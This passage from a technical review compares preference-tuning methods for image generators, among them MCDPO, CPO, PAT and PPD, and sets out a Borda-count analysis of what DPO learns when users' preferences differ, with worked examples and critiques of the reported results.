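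Something like this happened in the experiments when every entry was always present in training. The win rate is how often a scorer rates the tuned model's image higher than one from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. It reached 96.0% on aesthetics but only 49.2% on CLIP, slightly worse than no tuning. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the easier attribute dominating the gradient.

They address this by randomly setting entries to 0 during training. They drop the CLIP entry 15% of the time and each of the other three scorers' entries 20% of the time, but never the person's choice. About 56% of examples have at least one entry dropped. If the aesthetics entry is dropped from A's vector in the running example, the model receives (+1, 0, −1) and has to use alignment or detail to order the images.

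Dropping attributes raised the CLIP win rate to 57.6% and lowered the aesthetic win rate to 91.8%. When CLIP was always kept and only the other attributes were dropped, its win rate was almost the same, at 57.3%. So a hard attribute seems to benefit mainly from dropping the easy ones.

A dropped entry and a tie are both recorded as 0. A developer can therefore enter 0 for a missing judgment and still use the pair, but the model then gets the same input for two equally faithful images as for two whose faithfulness nobody checked.

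### Choosing attributes at generation time

There is no second image to compare with when someone uses the model, so the user supplies the vector they want. MCDPO runs the network once with "win" on the chosen attributes and once with "lose", then moves the image away from the second prediction. In terms of predicted noise, the rule is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,\gamma^{\text{lose}})+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,\gamma^{\text{win}})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,\gamma^{\text{lose}})\big]$$

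where $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $s$ is the guidance scale. This is classifier-free guidance with a vector added on each side. Someone who cared only about alignment in the running example could use (+1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0).

The table shows a single trained model's win rates when Jang and colleagues requested wins on one entry at a time.

| Requested win | PickScore (%) | Aesthetic (%) | HPSv2 (%) | CLIP (%) |
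|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's choice | 78.6 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 55.2 |
| PickScore | 78.2 | 79.0 | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 77.4 | 95.8 | 79.0 | 49.2 |
| HPSv2 | 77.0 | 79.4 | 85.6 | 59.0 |
| CLIP | 76.4 | 76.6 | 85.0 | 59.0 |
| All five | 86.2 | 91.8 | 93.4 | 57.6 |

Only the aesthetic score responds clearly to a request for a win on that score. Requesting a win on HPSv2 raises the CLIP win rate exactly as much as requesting a win on CLIP, and requesting PickScore does no more for PickScore than requesting the person's choice. Correlations between the training scores help explain this. PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP correlate with one another at 0.42 to 0.47, while the aesthetic predictor's correlations with the other scorers are between −0.07 and 0.11.

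The user therefore has one fairly independent control, for beauty, and several that overlap. Adding aesthetics to a request for wins on the person's choice and PickScore still lowered CLIP's win rate from 57.2% to 49.1%. The revised paper also describes a schedule that changes the emphasis between aesthetics and CLIP during denoising. It raised CLIP's win rate to 59.6% and left the average over all six scorers unchanged.

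Other methods give the model different information. *MIRO* (2025) supplies several reward scores from the start of pretraining, so the user can set the weight of each reward at generation. GenEval results were best with the aesthetics weight at 0.625. COS-DPO, by Ren, Xiao and colleagues, extends DPO by giving the model the weights of the objectives as an input. MCDPO's vector contains neither scores nor weights, so A's vector shows that A won on alignment and lost on aesthetics, but not that the margins were 2 and 4 points.

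### The comparison on equal data

Jang and colleagues compared MCDPO with ordinary DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 18% of Pick-a-Pic v2 for each. The last column averages the win rates from the four scorers that supplied vector entries and two others, ImageReward and MPS.

| Training pairs | Method | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | DPO | 66.7 |
| Conflict-free only | DPO | 78.7 |
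| Random | MCDPO | 81.1 |
| Conflicting only | DPO | 59.0 |
| Conflicting only | MCDPO | 77.0 |

The paper gives MCDPO's average win rate as 81.1, but the six individual rates average 81.4. It reports the same average, 66.7, for DPO on random pairs and for the publicly released Diffusion-DPO model, so the random-pairs row may not come from a new run on 18% of the data.

Removing pairs with conflicting judgments accounts for 12.0 points of the 14.4-point gap between DPO and MCDPO. This filter is nearly the same as Semi-DPO's unanimity rule without ImageReward's vote, and it works with the ordinary loss and no extra input. It also gave a better result on CLIP, at 62.8% compared with MCDPO's 57.6%. None of the reported guidance settings for MCDPO reached that figure, including the one that guided generation toward a win on CLIP alone.

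MCDPO's advantage is much clearer on conflicting pairs. DPO gained little from them, while MCDPO came within 2 points of DPO trained on conflict-free pairs. This result is also the best evidence that the model learns to combine attributes. In a conflicting pair, each image loses on at least one attribute, so a full vector of wins never appears in this training set. The closest examples are vectors in which dropping has replaced the losses with zeros. Yet the model did well when the team requested wins on every attribute.

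Part of the lead over conflict-free DPO may come from guidance. The revised paper tests a formula with separate strengths for the prompt and for the vector:

$$\begin{aligned}\hat\epsilon={}&\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\text{tie})+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(c,\text{tie})-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing,\text{tie})]\\&+s_r\,[\epsilon_\theta(c,\text{win})-\epsilon_\theta(c,\text{lose})]\end{aligned}$$

This takes four network runs per step, compared with two for ordinary guidance. The average win rate was 74.5% with $s_r$ at 1, 79.1% at 3 and 79.8% at 7.5. At the lowest strength, MCDPO had a lower average win rate than conflict-free DPO, which has no such control.

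Strong guidance can also inflate the scores. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that HPSv2 and ImageReward give higher scores to images made with a large guidance scale, even after quality has begun to suffer. It recommends estimating the ordinary guidance scale that a new method is equivalent to, and comparing the method with the original model at that scale. Jang and colleagues report every method at its own best guidance scale, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the extra guidance towards "win".

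### Scorers outside the vector, and people

ImageReward and MPS were not among the four scorers used for the vector, so they are a somewhat more independent test. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Pick-a-Pic prompts, MCDPO won 82.9% of comparisons on ImageReward and 76.8% on MPS. The released Diffusion-DPO model won 64.4% on ImageReward and 67.3% on MPS. The two scorers may still share biases with the other four, as the inpainting results of Shen and colleagues suggest for ImageReward.

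On SDXL, MCDPO used about 30,000 pairs, or 3% of the dataset. Its average win rate was 70.7%, against 64.0% for Diffusion-DPO, though Diffusion-DPO was again better on CLIP (61.2% against 58.2%). On the PartiPrompts collection, a competing method called DSPO did better than MCDPO on ImageReward (78.5% against 73.5%).

People also ranked images from five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 100 prompts. MCDPO had the best average rank, 2.14, followed by DSPO at 2.90. Diffusion-DPO averaged 3.28 and the original model 3.70. The paper reports that MCDPO came first 46.5% of the time, but the five first-place shares add up to only 79%, so the average ranks are safer to rely on.

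### How far the model separates the attributes

Jang and colleagues argue that conditioning on the vector trains five reward models inside one network. This requires a network large enough to hold all five and scorers accurate enough to fill in the vector correctly.

To test the first requirement, the team used the trained model as a judge. For each attribute, they combined the model's implicit rewards under "win" and "lose" and checked how often the result ordered two images correctly. They ran the same test on five specialist models, each trained on one entry.

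| Attribute or scorer | Specialist (%) | MCDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person's choice | 57.8 | 58.7 |
| PickScore | 61.0 | 61.7 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 67.1 | 66.2 |
| HPSv2 | 58.2 | 55.0 |
| CLIP | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Random guessing would be right half the time. MCDPO nearly matches the specialists except on HPSv2, so sharing a network reduces accuracy only slightly. But all of these models are weak at judging images. One that orders images correctly by CLIP score 59% of the time captures only roughly what raises that score.

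High accuracy would not prove that the model separates the two judgments either. HPSv2 and CLIP are correlated, so a model could do better than chance on CLIP by predicting HPSv2's preferences instead. A stricter test would use only pairs on which the two disagree and check whether the model's CLIP reward agrees with CLIP.

The specialists also generated images. Unexpectedly, the one trained on CLIP won only 49.2% of comparisons on CLIP, and the full model beat every specialist on the scorer that specialist was trained on. Jang and colleagues suggest that a single-entry model is still affected by conflicts with attributes missing from its vector. That is plausible, but ordinary DPO on CLIP labels gave a CLIP win rate of about 58% in the BalancedDPO experiments. Those experiments counted wins differently, but the gap may mean that something else went wrong in the specialists' training.

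The second requirement is harder to meet, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the scorers limits the result. When they flipped 10% or 20% of the entries at random, the average win rate fell by less than one point. A consistent bias would do more harm. If a scorer regularly mistook beauty for faithfulness, asking the model for faithfulness would partly make its images more beautiful instead.

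### A tree of criteria for paintings

MCDPO's vector has the same entries for every pair, which doesn't suit all subjects. A painting expert may ask whether a circular composition has something to break up the circle, but this question makes no sense for a triangular one. In *Beyond Binary Preference*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with painting experts to arrange such criteria in a tree. They call their training method Complex Preference Optimization (CPO).

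The tree has five levels. The top level has seven attributes: composition, colour, brushwork and texture, light and shadow, edges, perspective and space, and shape and form. These divide into narrower attributes, and the lowest level has 246 pairs of labels, each with one good label and one bad. Good and bad labels can apply to the same painting. For example, a painting can have the good label "circular composition" and the bad label for a closed circle with nothing to break its outline. Another may have a radial composition with an unclear centre. Some good labels exclude each other.

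An automatic agent used the tree to label 10,277 publicly available paintings. Ten people checked the labels on 100 of them and found 88.7% correct, ranging from 82.0% for shape and form to 96.2% for colour. They did not count missing labels.

Each example in the dataset is one painting with a description, its good labels and its bad labels, rather than a preference pair. The comparison comes from a second model.

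### Two targets from one noisy painting

Meng and colleagues first fine-tune an auxiliary model on the paintings, with the description and all the labels in the prompt. They then freeze this model and use it to guide the final model, which receives only the description. The final model should learn to produce good paintings without a list of good qualities in the prompt.

A training step works as follows:

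1. Add noise to a painting.
2. Run the auxiliary model on it with different labels to get a winner prediction and a loser prediction of the noise.
3. Move the final model towards the first prediction and away from the second.

The two predictions are

$$\begin{aligned}z^w&=(1-g)\,\epsilon_1(\text{bad})+g\,\epsilon_1(\text{description, good})\\z^l&=(1-g)\,\epsilon_1(\varnothing)+g\,\epsilon_1(\text{description, good, bad})\end{aligned}$$

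where $\epsilon_1$ is the auxiliary model's prediction and $g$, normally 2, sets how far to exaggerate the difference. Suppose a prediction were a single number, 0.30 with the bad labels and 0.20 with the description and good labels. Then $z^w$ is −0.30 + 0.40 = 0.10, beyond the good prediction on the side away from the bad one. If the prediction is 0.22 with an empty prompt and 0.26 with everything, $z^l$ is 0.30.

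The loser prediction includes the good labels because many bad labels are meaningless without them. For example, the bad label "nothing breaks the circle" makes sense only if the composition is circular.

The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, but it measures the errors against these two predictions instead of the noise added to two different images. For example, the error $e^w_\theta$ becomes $\|z^w-\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, the squared distance between the final model's prediction and the winner prediction.

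Meng and colleagues found this loss unstable. The algebra shows one reason. Both targets apply to the same noisy painting, so the squared terms in $\epsilon_\theta$ cancel and the difference inside the loss, $(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\text{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\text{ref}})$, reduces to

$$-2\,(z^w-z^l)\cdot(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

The loss keeps falling as the prediction moves from $z^l$ towards $z^w$ and beyond it. In the example, training would continue to lower the model's prediction after it reached 0.10.

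The team's explanation is that the push away from the loser grows with distance while the pull towards the winner shrinks. They replace the loser prediction with a new target,

$$z^{l\prime}=\epsilon_\theta+\frac{\epsilon_\theta-z^l}{\|\epsilon_\theta-z^l\|}\,\|\epsilon_\theta-z^w\|$$

and train the model to approach it. The new target lies directly away from $z^l$, at the same distance from the current prediction as $z^w$. If the model currently predicts 0.24, it is 0.14 from $z^w$, so the new target is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. The two forces then have equal strength and both fade as the prediction nears $z^w$. Meng and colleagues report that this made training more than ten times faster, though the two versions finished with similar scores on most measures.

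### Results on paintings

The agent that labelled the data also counted bad labels in 300 generated images per model.

| Model | Bad labels per image | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 5.84 | 0.1963 | 0.2646 | 0.518 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 5.79 | 0.2080 | 0.2906 | 0.919 |
| SDXL with CPO | 5.18 | 0.2083 | 0.3039 | 0.931 |
| FLUX | 5.12 | 0.2005 | 0.2853 | 0.870 |
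| FLUX with Diffusion-DPO | 4.40 | 0.2113 | 0.3210 | 1.152 |
| FLUX with CPO | 3.78 | 0.2113 | 0.3212 | 1.153 |

CPO left about 11% fewer bad labels than Diffusion-DPO on SDXL and 14% fewer on FLUX. The two methods get nearly the same results from the general scorers, except that CPO has a higher HPSv2 score on SDXL. That advantage is doubtful because it depends on the choice of $g$. HPSv2 was 0.304 at the default of 2 but between 0.282 and 0.287 at every other setting tested from 1 to 3, where CPO would have scored below Diffusion-DPO.

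Ten participants with training in art or design compared images for 150 prompts on the seven main attributes. They chose FLUX with CPO over FLUX with Diffusion-DPO in 84.1% of judgments, although the general scorers rated the two almost equally. On SDXL, CPO won 63.5% of judgments, with both models also using an extra negative model during generation. Because the participants judged by the same seven attributes that had guided the training, their choices show success on those criteria but not whether other viewers would prefer the paintings.

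Meng and colleagues also tested how much the detailed labels mattered. When they averaged the seven attributes into one score, SDXL's images had 5.84 bad labels, the same as without tuning. Training on a win or loss for each attribute lowered this to 5.27, and training on the full tree lowered it to 5.18. Most of the improvement therefore came from keeping the attributes separate, and the finer labels added little. But the averaged version also left ImageReward almost unchanged, at 0.519, so that run may have failed to train properly. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much averaging hurts.

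The method depends on how well the auxiliary model responds to the labels. The team measured the overlap between a painting's labels and those the agent found in images from the auxiliary model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When the prompt contained only the description and good labels, and guidance steered away from the bad labels, the overlap was 0.78 for good labels and 0.39 for bad ones. When the prompt asked for the bad labels, their overlap was 0.43. The auxiliary model thus produced nearly as many of the listed faults when steered away from them as when asked to include them, so the bad labels probably give CPO a weak training signal.

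## Weights that differ between users

MCDPO and CPO keep the attributes separate, but they still train one set of preferences for everyone. In the cube-and-sphere pair, suppose a textbook illustrator needs the cube in the right place and a poster designer cares mostly about looks:

| User | Weights: alignment, aesthetics, detail | Image A | Image B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 7.25 | 6.60 | A |
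| Poster designer | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 5.80 | 8.00 | B |

Two users who weight the attributes differently may label the same pair differently. Each label is correct for the person who gave it, but a dataset with one label per pair can hold only one of them. In AGFSync, that label reflects the weights the developers found by grid search. In VisionReward, it reflects the average weighting of the people who labelled two public datasets. In Pick-a-Pic, it depends on who judged the pair.

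### Fitting one person's weights

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, published in October, fit separate weights for each user. Their method, PAT, gives user $u$ the reward

$$r_u(x,c)=\sum_k \lambda_{u,k}\,s_k(x,c)$$

where $s_k$ is a score that all users share and $\lambda_{u,k}$ is the weight this user gives it. PAT chooses the weights that make the user's past choices most likely under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty on large weights. VisionReward learned its checklist weights in much the same way, but from everyone's choices together.

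The team first tested the method on five simulated users with known weights on five scores: CLIP, an aesthetic predictor, a formula for colourfulness, HPSv2 and PickScore. For each user, they labelled 200 image pairs from Pick-a-Pic with the user's true weighted reward, fitted the weights on 100 pairs and predicted the labels of the other 100. Over three repetitions, the fitted weights predicted 89% to 91% of the labels, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single score.

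The weights themselves were less accurate than the predictions. The table shows one simulated user, with the fitted weights averaged over the three repetitions.

| Score | True weight | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Colourfulness | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| HPSv2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| PickScore | 0.22 | 0.44 |

PickScore's weight doubled and the aesthetic predictor's fell to zero. PickScore already favours attractive images, so it can replace the aesthetic predictor on most pairs. A developer who read these weights as a description of the user would wrongly conclude that the user did not care about aesthetics.

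### The 631 heaviest users of Pick-a-Pic

For real users, Bai and colleagues needed scores that cover more kinds of taste. A vision-language model checked 50,000 images for 512 visual properties, such as art style, palette and mood. A neural network compressed the 512 answers to 50 numbers, and a second network learned to take an image and its prompt and predict 50 scores based on those numbers. It also learned to give the image people preferred a higher value on all 50 scores, so each score partly measures overall preference.

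The test covered the 631 users with the most pairs. The team held out 50 pairs per user and fitted the weights on the rest. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each version predicted correctly. In the "updated" column, training alternated between fitting the weights and improving the scoring network.

| Weights | Scoring network fixed (%) | Scoring network updated (%) |
|---|---|---|
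| One set shared by all users | 65.9 | 69.5 |
| Separate set for each user | 74.7 | 77.1 |

Separate weights therefore added 8.8 points with the fixed network and 7.6 with the updated one. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in all four groups of users, even those with only 11 to 20 pairs for fitting. To avoid overfitting when a user has few pairs, PAT represents each user's weights as a shared set plus a personal deviation, and penalizes large deviations.

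Some of the gain may come from images that appear in both a user's fitting and test pairs. This overlap could occur because the winning image in Pick-a-Pic returns in the next comparison, and the team held out pairs rather than whole prompts. Testing on prompts the user had never written would separate taste from subject matter more clearly.

PAT adjusts the starting noise over 30 steps to raise the user's reward, regenerating the image at each step, and does not retrain the image model. GPT-5.5, rather than the users themselves, compared the results with ordinary Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, using a profile of each user's taste that it had written from ten of their past choices. It chose PAT's image 63.0% of the time. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor gave the ordinary images slightly higher scores, so PAT's advantage does not seem to come from making images better in general.

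### Fifteen opinions on each image: PAMELA

Pick-a-Pic has only one judge per pair, so it cannot show how often people disagree. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026) presents PAMELA, a dataset in which about 15 people rated each image. About 200 people gave some 70,000 ratings to 5,077 images from two recent models, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. They used a slider from "bad" to "excellent" to rate how beautiful they found each image and how much they liked it.

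The paper measures disagreement through pairs of images that two people ranked in opposite orders, but gives no single figure for how much the ratings vary. A scorer that ignores the user must be right for one person and wrong for the other, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50%. The team's personalized scorer reached 61.4% for people whose ratings it had trained on and 55.2% for new people. Some of these disagreements are probably noise. When the team excluded pairs of images that a person had rated similarly, the scorer's accuracy on the remaining test pairs rose to nearly 80%.

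For a new user, the scorer uses 15 images the user has rated to find the five training users with the most similar taste, then blends their learned profiles. The blend is a weak guide to the new user's taste, predicting 66.3% of new users' choices on all pairs, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which uses no information about the user. Across PAMELA and two older datasets, a version without learned user profiles did slightly better on new users (71.9% against 70.6%), though worse on users seen in training.

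Maerten and colleagues also used the scorer to choose among rewritten prompts and asked people to compare the resulting images. On an Elo scale, images tailored to the person judging scored 1065, images tailored to someone else 1038 and images from the original prompt 1016. Almost half of the improvement over the original prompt therefore did not depend on whose taste the images were tailored to. By the usual Elo formula, people would choose an image tailored to them over one tailored to someone else about 54% of the time.

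In PAMELA, each person gave an image only one overall rating, so the ratings don't show why people disagreed. Two people may weigh colour and composition differently, or they may disagree about which colours look good. PAT's weights can represent the first kind of difference, but they can represent the second only if the colours in question are scored separately.

### A user's examples as an input to DPO

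A developer can also give the image model information about the user during preference training. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PPD. A vision-language model reads four of the user's past choices, each with its prompt, preferred image and rejected image. PPD uses the output of one of that model's internal layers as a description $u$ of the user and passes it to the image model through new cross-attention units. Training changes only these new units.

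The loss is Diffusion-DPO with $u$ as an extra input to the trained model:

$$e^w_\theta=\|\epsilon^w-\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c,u)\|^2$$

The loser's error changes in the same way, and the reference model still receives only the prompt. If the illustrator chooses A and the poster designer chooses B, the two labels no longer contradict each other, because each applies to a different input. MCDPO does the same for attributes, replacing $u$ with the outcome vector.

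Dang and colleagues checked that the description contains information about the user. A classifier given the description could narrow 300 users down to 16, and those 16 included the right user 90% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. But Pick-a-Pic users tend to return to the same subjects, so the classifier may have relied on what people asked for as well as what they liked.

In a controlled test, three simulated users each followed one scorer. The last column shows a separate DPO model trained for each.

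| Scorer | Original Stable Cascade | Ordinary DPO | PPD | Separate DPO models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.97 | 32.48 | 32.66 | 32.96 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 5.33 | 5.46 | 5.92 | 6.42 |
| HPSv2 | 23.87 | 25.96 | 27.51 | 28.61 |

One PPD model achieved between 54% and 77% of the separate models' gains. It could also blend the three users' preferences when generating an image, and Dang and colleagues show that the aesthetic score falls as the weight moves from aesthetics to CLIP. For real users, GPT-4o chose PPD's images over the original model's 76% of the time. Bai and colleagues reproduced PPD and compared it with Stable Diffusion 3.5 instead, using a different judge, which chose PPD's images 58.5% of the time.

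Other methods do not rely on a vision-language model to describe the user. *PIPE* (Ryu, Hsu and colleagues) represents each person's reward as a mixture of a few basic user types, and *Premier* (2026) learns a description of each user directly during training.

### What DPO learns when nobody records the user

Most preference data goes into training without any information about who chose. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, work out what DPO then learns. Let $D(x')$ be the share of image $x'$ among the images sampled for comparison, and $P(x\succ x')$ the share of choices that favour $x$ over $x'$. The average win rate of $x$ is

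$$B(x)=\sum_{x'}D(x')\,P(x\succ x')$$

This is a version of the Borda count, a voting method that ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat on voters' lists. With enough data, DPO's implicit rewards rank the images in the same order as $B$.

The reason is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change in any image's implicit reward $r(x)$ makes no difference, which requires

$$\sum_{x'}D(x')\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(x')\big)=B(x)$$

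The left side rises with $r(x)$, so an image with a higher average win rate must have a higher implicit reward.

If everyone had the same reward and chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, $D$ would not matter, because DPO would recover that reward from any mix of comparisons. When people's rewards differ, the mix can determine which image DPO ranks first. Suppose 60% of annotators have the poster designer's weights, 40% have the illustrator's, and each always picks the image with the higher total. Another image, K, scores 8 on alignment, 4 on aesthetics and 5 on detail. K matches A on alignment but scores lower on aesthetics and detail, so everyone prefers A to K. The poster designers prefer B to K, and the illustrators prefer K to B.

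A therefore beats B in 40% of choices and K in all of them, while B beats A and K in 60% each. The next table gives the average win rates when A and B are equally common and a comparison of an image with itself counts as half a win.

| Share of K among sampled images | A's win rate | B's win rate | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.505 | 0.555 | B |
| 20% | 0.560 | 0.560 | Tie |
| 33% | 0.633 | 0.567 | A |

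The annotators' preferences are the same in every row, and no annotator ranks K first. A moves ahead of B only because the data contains more weak images that A always beats. Averaged across annotators, B's total is higher than A's in every row, at 7.44 to 6.38.

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising one option's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others. They also estimated each political group's rewards for the answers to 1,519 survey questions. Changing how often the answers were compared could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

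The result is only approximate for Pick-a-Pic. It assumes that both images in a pair are independent draws from the same pool, but Pick-a-Pic shows winning images again. It also treats each image separately, but training a real model on one image changes its behaviour on similar ones. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) proves that DPO's output probabilities break two rules about how adding a voter may affect the result, and so also differ from a standard form of Borda voting.

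### When the voters are attributes

The Borda result depends only on how often each image wins, so it also applies if scorers supply the choices. Suppose training picks one of the three attributes at random to label each pair and splits ties evenly. A then beats B a third of the time and K five-sixths of the time, while B beats K two-thirds of the time. B ranks first if K makes up less than half of the sampled images, and A ranks first if K makes up more. Labeling each pair by majority instead removes the reversal here, since B beats both A and K, and A beats K. The order would still depend on sampling if the majorities formed a cycle.

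Shirali and colleagues recommend maximizing the average reward across users because, they argue, counting some people more than others needs a strong justification. That argument does not apply to a CLIP score or an aesthetic score, so a developer is free to weight them unequally.

Their main impossibility result does not carry over either. They prove that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous choices, because a choice does not show how strongly the person felt. In one of their examples, 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10% find offensive, and DPO ranks that answer first even though its average reward is lower. A developer who collects judgments of attributes usually has a score for each one and can see that one lead is 4 points and another is 1, although the scales may not be comparable.

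Unanimous votes also mean different things in the two cases. If people choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, and $\Delta_u$ is person $u$'s reward for A minus their reward for B, the odds that a unanimous vote favours A are

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big)$$

For one illustrator and one poster designer, the sum is 0.65 − 2.20 = −1.55, so about 18% of their unanimous votes would go to A. The average reward can therefore be recovered from unanimous votes, and Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, a DPO-like loss that reliably recovers it must ignore every vote that isn't unanimous. Unlike users' votes, scorers' judgments have no randomness. The alignment scorer always rates A higher and the aesthetic scorer always rates B higher, so they are never unanimous on this pair, and a filter like Semi-DPO's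 gets no information from it about the trade-off.

Users who disagree can also get different images, such as A for the illustrator and B for the poster designer. Separate images can't resolve a conflict between alignment and aesthetics, because every image is judged on both.
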